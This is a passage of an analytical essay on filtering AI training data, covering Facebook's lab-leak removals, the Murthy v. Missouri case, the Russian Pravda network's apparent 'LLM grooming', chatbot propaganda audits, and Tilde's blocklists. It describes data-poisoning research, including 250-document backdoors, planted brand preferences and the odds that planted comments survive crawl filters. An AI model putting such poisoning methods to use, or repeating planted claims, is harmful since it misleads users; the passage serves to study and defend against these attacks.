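Facebook had been demoting what it called conspiracy theories about the origin of the coronavirus since early 2020. On February 8, 2021, it began removing more false claims about the pandemic. Rosen (2020) announced the change in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a post that the company kept updating. The new list included the claim that the virus was "man-made or manufactured". Facebook said it had consulted the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, which had "debunked" the claim, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*.

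"Man-made" is narrower than "leaked from a lab", because a lab can also accidentally release a natural virus that scientists collected from bats. Facebook may not have distinguished between the two claims. In his dissent in *Murthy*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the company removed posts about the lab-leak theory "wholesale".

In February most experts who spoke publicly thought the virus had spread naturally from animals. The day after Facebook's announcement, a WHO-led team in Wuhan called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". That finding didn't debunk the hypothesis, and within days the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open.

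In May, eighteen scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* asking for a proper investigation of both natural spillover and a laboratory accident. On May 26, President Biden disclosed that US intelligence agencies were divided and gave them 90 days to look further. That same day, Facebook stopped removing the claim "in light of ongoing investigations", ending a ban that had lasted three and a half months. *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021) and *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2021) both connected the change to the renewed debate.

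The question has stayed open since. Alito wrote in 2024 that the FBI and the Department of Energy had both found the lab-leak theory "probably correct". That is true, but the department had low confidence in its view and other agencies leaned toward a natural origin. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, also with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO expert group judged that the available evidence favored an animal source, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary data.

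The claim as Facebook worded it has held up less well than the broader lab-leak theory. Most US agencies concluded in 2021 that the virus had not been genetically engineered, though again with low confidence. So Facebook may well have been removing a false claim. Its mistake was to treat the question as settled when the evidence in February was inconclusive, and this would have been a mistake even if proof of a natural origin had appeared the following week.

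### Deciding before the facts are in

In the laptop case, suspicion about the origin of the emails was treated as proof. Better information would have prevented that mistake, and a frank answer from the FBI might have been enough. But no information about the speakers could have fixed the lab-leak rule, because Facebook could have confirmed the identity of everyone who called the virus man-made and still learned nothing about where the virus came from. Facebook enforced the view that experts held at the time as if it were settled.

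Before removing text as fake, a lab should therefore have evidence about the source beyond a resemblance to what somebody warned it to expect. It also shouldn't treat experts' current rejection of a claim as a sign that the text is fake.

The platforms' defense is that they had to decide before anyone knew the facts. If the emails had come from Russian hackers, waiting for proof could have let the operation influence voters before the election. In early 2021 thousands of people were dying of COVID-19 every day, and Facebook was trying to follow the advice of health authorities. Zuckerberg wrote that the company had made choices that, "with the benefit of hindsight and new information", it wouldn't make again.

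Facebook's treatment of the laptop story is fairly defensible. It slowed the story's spread instead of blocking it, and it meant to stop once the fact-checkers replied. But a temporary measure without a deadline can easily outlast the days that matter before an election. In the United States, Facebook no longer demotes posts that are awaiting fact-checks. Twitter's treatment is harder to defend because it could have labeled the story from the start.

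Uncertainty is a much worse defense of the lab-leak rule, because Facebook justified that rule by denying there was any uncertainty. It's also hard to see why the rule was urgent. A false cure can kill someone who tries it, but a person can believe a laboratory made the virus and still get vaccinated.

### Pressure from the government

Biden administration officials pressed Facebook hard in 2021, mostly about vaccines. Barrett's opinion quotes the White House director of digital strategy, Rob Flaherty, complaining about a post Facebook had left up: "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." Another official wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". White House officials also publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

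Historians will probably argue for some time about how much White House pressure had to do with Facebook's lab-leak rule. Barrett noted that Facebook announced its expanded policy in early February, before White House officials began communicating with the company. Alito cited internal documents from another Republican staff report, the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024). One of them attributed the change to "tense conversations with the new Administration". In July 2021 the Facebook executive Nick Clegg asked why the company had removed the claim. A colleague replied, "Because we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more," and added, "We shouldn't have done it," National Review reported. At a House hearing, Chairman Jim Jordan read out a message of July 16, 2021, in which Zuckerberg asked his top executives whether they could mention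 White House pressure "to censor the lab leak theory".

These messages are good evidence that Facebook's leaders thought pressure had played a part. But most of them date from five months after the decision, when Biden was accusing platforms of "killing people", which gave the executives a motive to blame him. The phrase "and others" could also include journalists and health groups who wanted more removals. Facebook had been demoting the claim on its own initiative for a year, and it probably went further in part to satisfy an administration it expected to be demanding.

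Zuckerberg's August 2024 letter doesn't settle the matter. He wrote that senior officials "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" over COVID-19 content, including humor and satire, and that the pressure was wrong, but also that "it was our decision" what to take down. He didn't mention the lab-leak claim, and he described the FBI's warning about the Bidens, which came while Trump was president, as "a separate situation". The White House responded that it had encouraged responsible action during a deadly pandemic and that companies should make their own choices, as reported in The Hill's *House Republicans take victory lap over Mark Zuckerberg letter* (2024).

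*Murthy v. Missouri* was the main lawsuit over whether such pressure broke the law. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of officials and agencies in 2022. A district court found that officials had probably coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms, and ordered them to stop. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the Supreme Court overturned it in June 2024 by six votes to three.

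The majority ruled only on standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show an injury that the court could remedy. To get an order against future conduct, the plaintiffs had to show that a particular official was likely to cause a particular platform to restrict one of them again. They couldn't, partly because the platforms had begun restricting their COVID-19 posts before the officials' messages started and those messages had tapered off by 2022. Barrett added that many of the district court's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous". Alito thought that the healthcare activist Jill Hines had standing and that the officials' conduct was "blatantly unconstitutional", a question the majority did not decide.

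The case then returned to the district court, and after Trump took office in 2025 the government stopped defending the officials. Two plaintiffs left the suit because they had joined the government. Jay Bhattacharya became director of the National Institutes of Health, and Martin Kulldorff took a post in its parent department. The remaining parties signed a settlement on March 23, 2026, and Judge Terry Doughty accepted it two days later, ending the case (McFarland, 2026, *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends*).

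The *Consent Decree* that settled the case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana is narrow. For ten years it bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening five platforms to make them suppress the plaintiffs' posts, and from directing or vetoing the platforms' moderation decisions. It protects no users other than the plaintiffs. It also doesn't bind the White House, whose staff wrote the harshest messages, or the FBI, which warned of a hack. The three agencies may still tell a platform that a post is false, as long as they make no threat.

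In *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, Missouri's attorney general presented the decree as a victory over a "censorship regime." But DiResta (2026) emphasizes in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that the parties had agreed it was not an admission of anything. She observes that the passage about censorship merely repeats the plaintiffs' allegations, and that two of the three subjects it lists, including the laptop story, predate the Biden administration.

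DiResta isn't neutral, since Hines and another *Murthy* plaintiff had sued her and other disinformation researchers. But the text of the decree supports her reading. In July, Masnick (2026) reported in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* that the suit against the researchers had been dismissed. In May, the Justice Department (2026) also settled a suit by Alex Berenson, a critic of COVID-19 vaccines whom Twitter had banned. Neither settlement produced a ruling on whether officials had acted illegally.

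Government pressure has no bearing on whether a speaker is real, though it can affect how carefully a company checks. Governments also make demands of AI companies, and a lab that receives a warning or a list of websites from an official is in roughly the same position as Facebook when the FBI warned it. Even an honest warning may not be evidence about the particular text the lab is checking.

### Putting the text back

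Twitter corrected its mistake about the Post's article by unblocking a link, and Facebook could stop removing lab-leak posts the day it changed its mind. A lab can't correct a trained model this way. If it decides it wrongly left text out of a corpus, it can add the text to the next one, but the existing model won't learn from it without further training. A model with web search may find the missing articles when a user asks about them, but this does much less for what the model says without searching.

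If an AI lab had built a training corpus in March 2021 using Facebook's rule, its filter would have removed sincere posts arguing that the virus came from a laboratory and kept the articles that called the idea debunked. By June, Facebook's users could argue about it again, but the lab's model would still have learned mostly one side. Products built on that model would have had the same gap, probably without their developers knowing.

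The Post also knew at once that Twitter had blocked it, and it could complain in print. The people whose posts the lab removed had neither advantage. Common Crawl might still hold their posts, but the lab could find them again only if it had recorded what it removed and why.

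## Text planted for AI models

Unlike the New York Post and the people who called the coronavirus man-made, who were real speakers, the Pravda network is a large group of news sites with a hidden operator, no reporters and very few readers. Many researchers believe it publishes mainly for AI models. This makes it one of the clearest cases for filtering a lab is likely to meet, though it is much less clear how much harm the filtering prevents.

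### News sites without reporters

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 sites in three groups. The oldest sites date from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news, such as sports and festivals, for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 appeared after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and covered Ukrainian towns. In June 2023 the operator launched five sites with "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their addresses, for readers in Western countries that supported Ukraine.

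These sites use software to copy all their articles from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and to translate many of them. One French article mistranslated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". The five new sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

The network has grown a great deal since then. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the network, counts about 15 million articles from June 2023 to late October 2026, on 88 websites in 47 languages. The sites now add around 18,000 articles a day. Older estimates are less reliable. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, put the output for 2024 at 3.6 million articles, and many news reports repeated that figure. CheckFirst's count includes only about 3 million articles from the whole period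 before 2025, perhaps because it excludes suspected duplicates.

VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

The French site names its source at the bottom of each article, even when that source is a Russian news agency. But the sites deceive readers about who runs them by posing as independent news outlets for dozens of countries. VIGINUM linked the sites through technical traces. The five newest shared a server address in Russia and had identical page code, and the older groups used the same icon or neighboring addresses. VIGINUM works for a government that supports Ukraine, and its report also calls much of the content misleading, but the technical evidence doesn't depend on any view of the war. VIGINUM published the addresses so that others could check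 that evidence.

Blocking the sites also removes very little original text from a corpus, since nearly everything on them is a copy and the lab can still use the originals. Removing duplicates instead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A machine translation into Finnish doesn't match the Russian original. Where two copies do match, a rule like Olmo 3's, which keeps the one with the latest crawl date, could discard the news agency's page and keep the Pravda page. At least one developer already blocks the network, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a European language model.

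### Who the articles are for

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network was probably flooding the training data of language models. The project called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing text in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it.

The main argument for this theory is that hardly anyone reads the sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 unique visitors a month, while the Russian state outlet RT drew an estimated 14.4 million monthly visits. Telegram channels linked to the network averaged 43 followers. An operator who publishes thousands of articles a day for so few readers may well intend them for machines.

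The operator may instead want search traffic. VIGINUM found in 2023 that the French site ranked poorly on Google for broad searches but could come first for narrow ones about current events. The operator might also care more about impressing whoever pays for the work. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, notes that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

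NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, also cites John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI." His remark is good evidence of his ambitions, but NewsGuard doesn't show that he has any say in how TigerWeb runs its sites.

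The evidence of intent is better for a different Russian company, the Social Design Agency. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its internal documents from 2023 to 2026. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), an account of Bloomberg's story, reports that the company planned to influence search engines and chatbots with reference sites that looked like Wikipedia and about 200,000 web pages for a project in Germany. The company had created at least three of the imitation Wikipedias before a hosting provider blocked them.

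Some Russian operators try to influence AI models, and TigerWeb is probably one of them. But a lab doesn't have to prove this before it blocks the Pravda sites, because the sites are inauthentic whether or not they were meant to influence AI models.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

NewsGuard's audit made the network famous. In early 2025 the company tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, such as that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social media platform. For each claim, its analysts wrote a neutral prompt, a prompt that treated the claim as true, and a prompt meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 34 percent repeated the claim, 48 percent debunked it and 18 percent did neither.

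NewsGuard's rate of one third is a poor result for the chatbots, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users got false answers. A third of the prompts were written as if by a bad actor, and NewsGuard gave no separate results for the other two kinds of prompt. It also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

The result also doesn't show that the Pravda network was responsible. About 150 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to Pravda articles containing false claims. Two of the chatbots never cited sources, which explains some of the difference. But since the network copies everything it publishes, a chatbot could have picked up any of these claims from RT, a Telegram channel or another site that repeated it.

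*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reported a much lower figure. In April 2025 its researchers tested four chatbots from locations in Britain and Switzerland, running each of 13 prompts 32 times in all. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five concerned obscure claims that closely matched Pravda articles. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support the claim. The repeated runs help measure how much a chatbot's answers vary, but 13 prompts are a small sample of what people might ask.

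The study attributes the citations to gaps in reliable coverage, which researchers call data voids. When a user asks about something that no reputable outlet has covered, a chatbot that searches the web uses whatever it finds. The citations fit this explanation, since 14 came in answers to NewsGuard's prompts, the other 20 came in answers to the study's own obscure prompts, and none came in answers about widely debunked claims.

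The study takes this pattern as evidence against grooming because successful grooming would show up across all kinds of prompts. That doesn't follow, because someone who floods the web with propaganda should expect to succeed first on subjects that nobody else has written about, as the French Pravda site did on Google. Gaps in coverage make the flood effective, and a propagandist can create them by inventing events that no honest reporter would have covered. The study concedes that some gaps may be artificial.

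*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, later tested only such gaps, using questions about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of their answers, including answers that went on to cast doubt on the claim. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent. The answers also varied when a question was repeated. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, Mistral sometimes answered yes and sometimes found no evidence.

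NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the most useful recent test, compares chatbots with search engines, which people would probably use instead. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. In July they put the questions to six popular chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and they failed to challenge a claim less often than the search engines did. A search engine counted as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either the chatbots or the search engines.

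| Test | What the testers asked | Chatbots | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 false claims, with neutral, leading and malicious prompts | 10 | 450 | About 34% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts on widely debunked and obscure claims | 4 | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims, with neutral and leading questions | 6 | 180 | About 75% debunked the claim |
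| GDI, 2026 | Questions on topics with little mainstream coverage | 2 | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a caveat |

These numbers can't be read as a trend because the testers used different claims and NPR dropped the malicious prompts. NPR also counted muddled answers as failures, whereas *LLMs grooming or data voids?* counted only answers that supported the falsehood. Google told NPR that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, which is probably true of every test in the table. Together, the tests suggest that chatbots handle widely covered falsehoods fairly well and obscure ones badly, but none of them shows how often real users ask about the obscure ones.

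### Searching is not training

Most of the wrong answers in these tests probably came from live web search, so filtering the training corpus would have changed few of them. All the chatbots NPR tested had internet access, and one question was about the shelling of a Ukrainian monastery a month earlier, which the models had almost certainly not learned about from a training corpus. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, about two weeks before the report came out.

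Search is also easier to fix, because a company can stop its chatbot from retrieving a site today and reverse the decision tomorrow. GDI tried this on Claude with an exclusion list of 191 sites. Without the list, sites on it appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with the list they appeared for one. But the answers agreed with the claim about as often either way (10 times in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to prove much, but the result makes sense if other sites carried the same claims. Better coverage might help more than blocking, because it would give the chatbot reliable sources to find.

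Training still matters, partly because it affects how a model evaluates the material it finds. NPR reports that University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack and others found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false claims. A topic filter that removed everything about a planted story would also remove fact-checks of it.

Honest publishers can also leave gaps in a corpus by withdrawing from it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that the number of pages from editorially independent public media in English web crawls fell several-fold after mid-2024. They attribute the drop to publishers opting out of crawlers, which the Pravda network has not done.

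### What reached Common Crawl

The best public evidence on training data comes from an April 2026 paper by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

That is rapid growth from almost nothing. A monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one crawl, they would make up one page in 50,000. But they make up a larger share of the pages about Ukraine, and perhaps a very large share of those about some obscure claim. DFRLab expects the problem to be worse in other languages, where models have less text to learn from.

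To find out whether such text gets into a model, DFRLab gave Meta's large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. A model that reproduces a long passage word for word was almost certainly trained on it.

They couldn't test the Pravda network this way. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and few newer base models of that size are publicly available. They tested other propaganda instead. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It also reproduced a press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, about a documentary on the Iraq War.

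It did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the covert Russian campaign Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. It also did not reproduce news articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Common Crawl had mostly saved empty pages from Glassbridge's sites, because they displayed their text in a way its crawler couldn't read.

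RT published its biolab article under its own name, and CGTN was open about its press release, so both were authentic speakers. With this method, DFRLab detected no trace of the covert sites it tested, apart from some press releases and contact details connected with the Glassbridge firms. DFRLab presents the RT article as evidence that propaganda has already compromised training data, but blocking fake networks would not have kept it out. To remove it, Meta would have needed a rule against state-controlled outlets or against the claim itself, and either rule needs a justification other than inauthenticity.

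A failed completion doesn't prove that Meta filtered out the Doppelgänger site, because a model can absorb a claim from many articles without memorizing any of them. Nor does a successful completion show that the model treats the text as true, or that an assistant built on it would repeat the claim to a user. DFRLab acknowledges that Meta filters its data and that nobody can precisely reconstruct a model's training corpus from outside, but still predicts that the Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects of interest to Russian foreign policy. The audit doesn't demonstrate that this will happen, though it may.

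### How much text it takes

DFRLab supports its warning with a study that Anthropic published in October 2025 together with two British bodies, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. The study found that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The required number stayed about the same regardless of the size of the model or its training corpus. By comparison, 40,000 articles sounds like far more than enough.

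The comparison is misleading. Graf and colleagues explain that those 250 documents created a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model sees a particular trigger. If the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, nothing in the rest of the data contradicts what the model learned about it, but a claim about Ukraine has to compete with everything else in the corpus about Ukraine. Nobody has shown that 250 articles can change a model's answers about a war, though the result may apply better to a village that only propagandists have written about.

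In an experiment closer to propaganda, Graf and colleagues trained small models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with a little planted text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then gave each model pairs of statements that were identical except for swapped names and checked which version it assigned a higher probability. A score of 50 percent would mean no overall preference.

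In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text that made up 0.1 percent of the training data raised the score for the favored company from 52.5 to 71.5 percent, a gain of 19.0 points. Training the model to act as an assistant, using examples with no planted text, then reduced the gain to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of it, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

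Even at a hundredth of the dose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gained 11.2 points before assistant training and 2.3 points after it. If one unfiltered crawl contained all 40,000 Pravda articles, their share of its pages would be about twice that lower dose. So their small share of Common Crawl isn't enough reason to dismiss them, at least for base models. But the planted text in the experiment always promoted the same preference, while the Pravda sites cover many topics.

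These results count against DFRLab's statement that only a full retraining can fix a model that has learned harmful content, because routine assistant training removed most of the measurable effect. That training may only have hidden the effect, though. Tam found that later training left a model's partisan structure in place and disconnected it from the output. The experiment also used brand preferences instead of political beliefs, and its largest model was about three hundred times smaller than the one DFRLab tested. Nobody has published the equivalent experiment with Pravda articles and a current model, so the harm that a blocklist prevents could be anywhere from negligible to serious on a few neglected subjects. A lab can still reasonably block the sites, since doing so has little downside.

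### What a list of sites leaves in

NewsGuard points out that the operator keeps adding new addresses, and that the same claims remain available from the sources that the network copies.

Planted text also spreads to sites that no lab would block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, mostly in Russian and Ukrainian. A page with such a link doesn't necessarily repeat a falsehood. But when an editor relies on a Pravda article, its claim enters the training data through Wikipedia, which developers often treat as high-quality text.

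Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much a blocklist of known propaganda sites misses. Trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and judged that 388 supported at least one of twenty narratives common in Russian propaganda. The blocklist missed most of these pages, because such pages also appear on mainstream sites.

This is a failure for a lab that wants to remove the narratives, but mostly the right outcome for one that wants to remove fake sources. The twenty narratives include the claims that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt the EU's own economy and that the United States seeks global dominance. Plenty of people sincerely believe both. A columnist who argues against sanctions under her own name isn't part of the Pravda network just because its software copies articles that make the same argument.

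Tonneau and colleagues conclude that detecting propaganda requires reading the content. Their two coders usually agreed about concrete assertions but disagreed more often about interpretation. A third coder had to break a tie only 4 percent of the time on the claim that the Ukrainian army is weak because it has gay soldiers, but 25 percent of the time on whether Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions. A content filter would thus be least reliable on matters of interpretation, where sincere people are most likely to disagree.

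### Planted comments on real sites

Instead of running forty sites of his own, the contractor who opposes wind farms could have software post comments under other people's articles, where a blocklist of fake sites won't catch them. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would end up in a training corpus. They simulated the process on pages Common Crawl had already saved, without posting anything on live websites.

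Three things have to happen. The page must have a comment section, which was true of 3.4 percent of the roughly 182,000 pages they examined. The comment must survive text extraction, which happened 71.9 percent of the time. Finally, the page must pass the filters, and 5.5 percent did. Multiplying the three gives the overall chance:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 percent

Out of 100,000 pages, about 3,400 would have comment sections, 2,440 of those would still contain the planted comment after extraction, and around 134, or 0.13 percent of the original pages, would reach the corpus. Wikipedia makes up about half that share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, at 0.067 percent. The 0.13 percent figure is the share of pages that somebody could affect by trying to comment on all of them. It doesn't measure how many planted comments are in any corpus today.

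The true rate could be lower, because some sites have bot defenses that don't show up in a saved page. It could also differ at other labs, since Graf and colleagues tested only the filters used for Olmo 3.

The filters passed 7.2 percent of pages that kept their genuine comments and 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. The filters rejected more than nine in ten pages of both kinds but didn't usefully distinguish real commenters from bots.

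Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed crude attacks, such as strings of nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. A good rewrite keeps a page's meaning, including any planted claims.

The surest defense is to strip out every comment before training. This requires no political judgment, but it removes sincere comments along with planted ones. The farmer's neighbors may have no websites of their own, and a discussion beneath a local news article may be the only place their views on the wind farm appear in Common Crawl. A lab that deletes all comments keeps the article but loses the neighbors' replies, including any that correct the article.

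Website owners can filter out some planted text with less damage. They can require accounts, limit how fast anyone can post and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. These target the behavior of bots, and a lab could keep the comments from sites that adopt these measures.

Blocking the Pravda sites doesn't require this trade-off, because one operator controls them and almost nothing on them is original. A comment section usually belongs to a real publisher and contains the words of many real people, even if a bot has also posted there. Deleting the whole section to prevent an effect that shrank to 2.6 points in the only comparable experiment would be hard to justify, unless the lab had evidence of a much larger effect on its own models.

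## TildeOpen, which removed topics as well as websites

Tilde, a language technology company in Latvia, blocked the Pravda network and also removed text on four subjects from the Russian part of its training corpus, regardless of who wrote it. Because Tilde published its reasons, its model is a useful example of how a filter for fake sources can become a filter for topics.

TildeOpen is a 30-billion-parameter base model that anyone can download. It covers 34 European languages, many of which other developers serve badly. Russian is one of 17 languages Tilde particularly wanted to serve well, and only four human languages take up more of the corpus.

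### Websites that Tilde said it had to block

Tilde first removed blocklisted websites from its data in every language. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the company's March 2026 report, the blocklist covered spam, pornography and known sources of disinformation. It also covered sites that Tilde describes as sanctioned under EU law or restricted by national regulators such as Latvia's. Tilde calls compliance with these restrictions "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice."

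That argument relies on three rules, none of which clearly applies to training data. If it were right, Tilde wouldn't need to defend this part of its blocklist.

| Rule | Who is on the list | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU broadcasting ban, 2022 | RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets | Nobody may distribute their content to the public in the EU |
| EU asset freeze, extended in July 2025 | TigerWeb, which runs the Pravda network | Nobody may supply it with money or other economic resources |
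| Latvian Electronic Communications Law, amended in 2022 | 413 websites by August 2025 | Internet providers must block access in Latvia |

The EU adopted the broadcasting ban on March 1, 2022, within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It has since added more outlets, including the news agency RIA Novosti. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) notes that the EU has not sanctioned TASS, another Russian state news agency, even though TASS is one of the Pravda network's five main sources.

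RT France, the French branch of the state broadcaster RT, challenged the ban and lost in July 2022. The EU's General Court agreed that the ban limited free expression but found it lawful and proportionate. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France's application* (2022), summarizes the reasons. The Russian state wholly funded RT France, which had broadcast material justifying the invasion and had not shown that its coverage was balanced overall. The judges considered this propaganda a threat to public order. They also held that the emergency justified imposing the ban without first hearing RT France.

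The court gave weight to the ban's limits. It was due to expire on July 31, 2022, and the Law and Public Policy Center (2022) notes that the ban left RT France free to conduct research and interviews and to broadcast outside the EU. Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *RT France v. Council*, raised "serious questions" about the court's reasoning. Part of that reasoning is also weaker now because the temporary ban was still in force four years later.

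RT France broadcast under its own name, so it was an authentic speaker. The court upheld the ban because of who controlled the outlet and what it broadcast. Those may be good reasons to keep a broadcaster off the air during a war, but they differ from the reason for blocking a fake network, which is that it deceives people about who is speaking.

### Whether the rules cover training

The broadcasting ban applies to "operators", a term the EU had not defined when a German court asked what it meant. The case concerned three people suspected of posting RT Germany videos on a free, donation-funded blog. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) defines an operator as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making such content available or transmitting it to the public, even if they earn no money from it or do it only briefly.

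That definition is very broad, but it still requires an audience. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) likewise interprets broadcasting as distributing any type of content "to an audience" by any means. The Commission applies the ban to search engines, social media and hosting services, and lets journalists use extracts to inform their readers. Its guidance doesn't mention AI training.

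When a developer copies an RT article into a private corpus, no audience receives it. The ban would apply more plausibly if the developer published the corpus, or if the finished model reproduced RT's articles for users. Tilde tested for this by giving its model the first half of each of 965 training documents and comparing the continuations with the originals. Only 51 overlapped substantially. Most of those were translations or code, and none of the few ordinary documents was in Russian.

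A lawyer could still argue that training on RT "contributes" to distributing it later. A cautious company may well choose to leave RT out because of that legal risk.

The ban matters much more for chatbots that fetch articles for their users. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reports on tests that Reporters Without Borders ran in June and August 2026. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all reproduced material from sanctioned outlets on request, while Meta AI refused. The group wants the EU to act against the companies.

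The case for a legal duty is weaker still for the Pravda network. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and other companies on July 15, 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU lists 9 individuals & 6 entities* (2025). A draft decision by the Council of the EU added that day's names to an asset-freeze list. The regulation behind it, *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2024), has a separate broadcasting ban with its own list. An asset freeze forbids paying TigerWeb or giving it anything it could turn into money, and a developer who copies its articles does neither.

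There are two ways around this, but both again concern distribution to the public. The Commission considers that distributing a sanctioned company's content can count as giving it an economic resource, because publicity is worth money. It also extends the broadcasting ban to new web addresses that people use to evade it, and sites that republish RT might well count as such addresses.

Tilde probably chose its data before the EU sanctioned TigerWeb on July 15. The European Open Source AI Index's *TildeOpen* dates the model to August 2025. Training took 1.5 million GPU-hours on 768 processors, or more than two months of continuous running, so it must have started before the sanctions if the August date is right.

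The Latvian regulator's decisions don't appear to apply throughout the EU, although Tilde also describes them as "binding across the European Union". According to Latvia's parliament (Saeima, 2022), the law lets the regulator restrict websites available in Latvia, and internet providers and the registry for .lv addresses carry out its decisions. The law places no requirements on companies that train models.

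The Latvian list is also a poor guide to which sites are fake, because the regulator selects sites largely for their content, such as support for the invasion. European Pravda's *Latvia blocks access to number of Russian websites* (2025) names among the blocked sites those of the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, Russia's Social Fund and a news portal for the city of Chelyabinsk. (European Pravda is a Ukrainian news site unconnected to the Pravda network.) Ukrainska Pravda's *Latvia blocks 17 portals spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) adds overclockers.ru, a site for computer hardware enthusiasts. The list grew from 71 sites in March 2022, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, to the 413 reported in European Pravda's *Latvia blocks ten more websites spreading Russian propaganda* (2025).

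A university that publishes under its own name is an authentic speaker, and filtering with a blocklist removes its course descriptions along with any defense of the war. If Tilde used the whole list, it also removed reviews of graphics cards from its corpus. Latvia may still have good reasons to block these sites for its residents.

Tilde could have defended blocking the Pravda sites on much better grounds than legal duty, because the sites hide who runs them and contain almost nothing original. The company instead called the whole step compliance, which let it avoid explaining why RT or a Russian university belongs on the same list.

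### Two hundred topics

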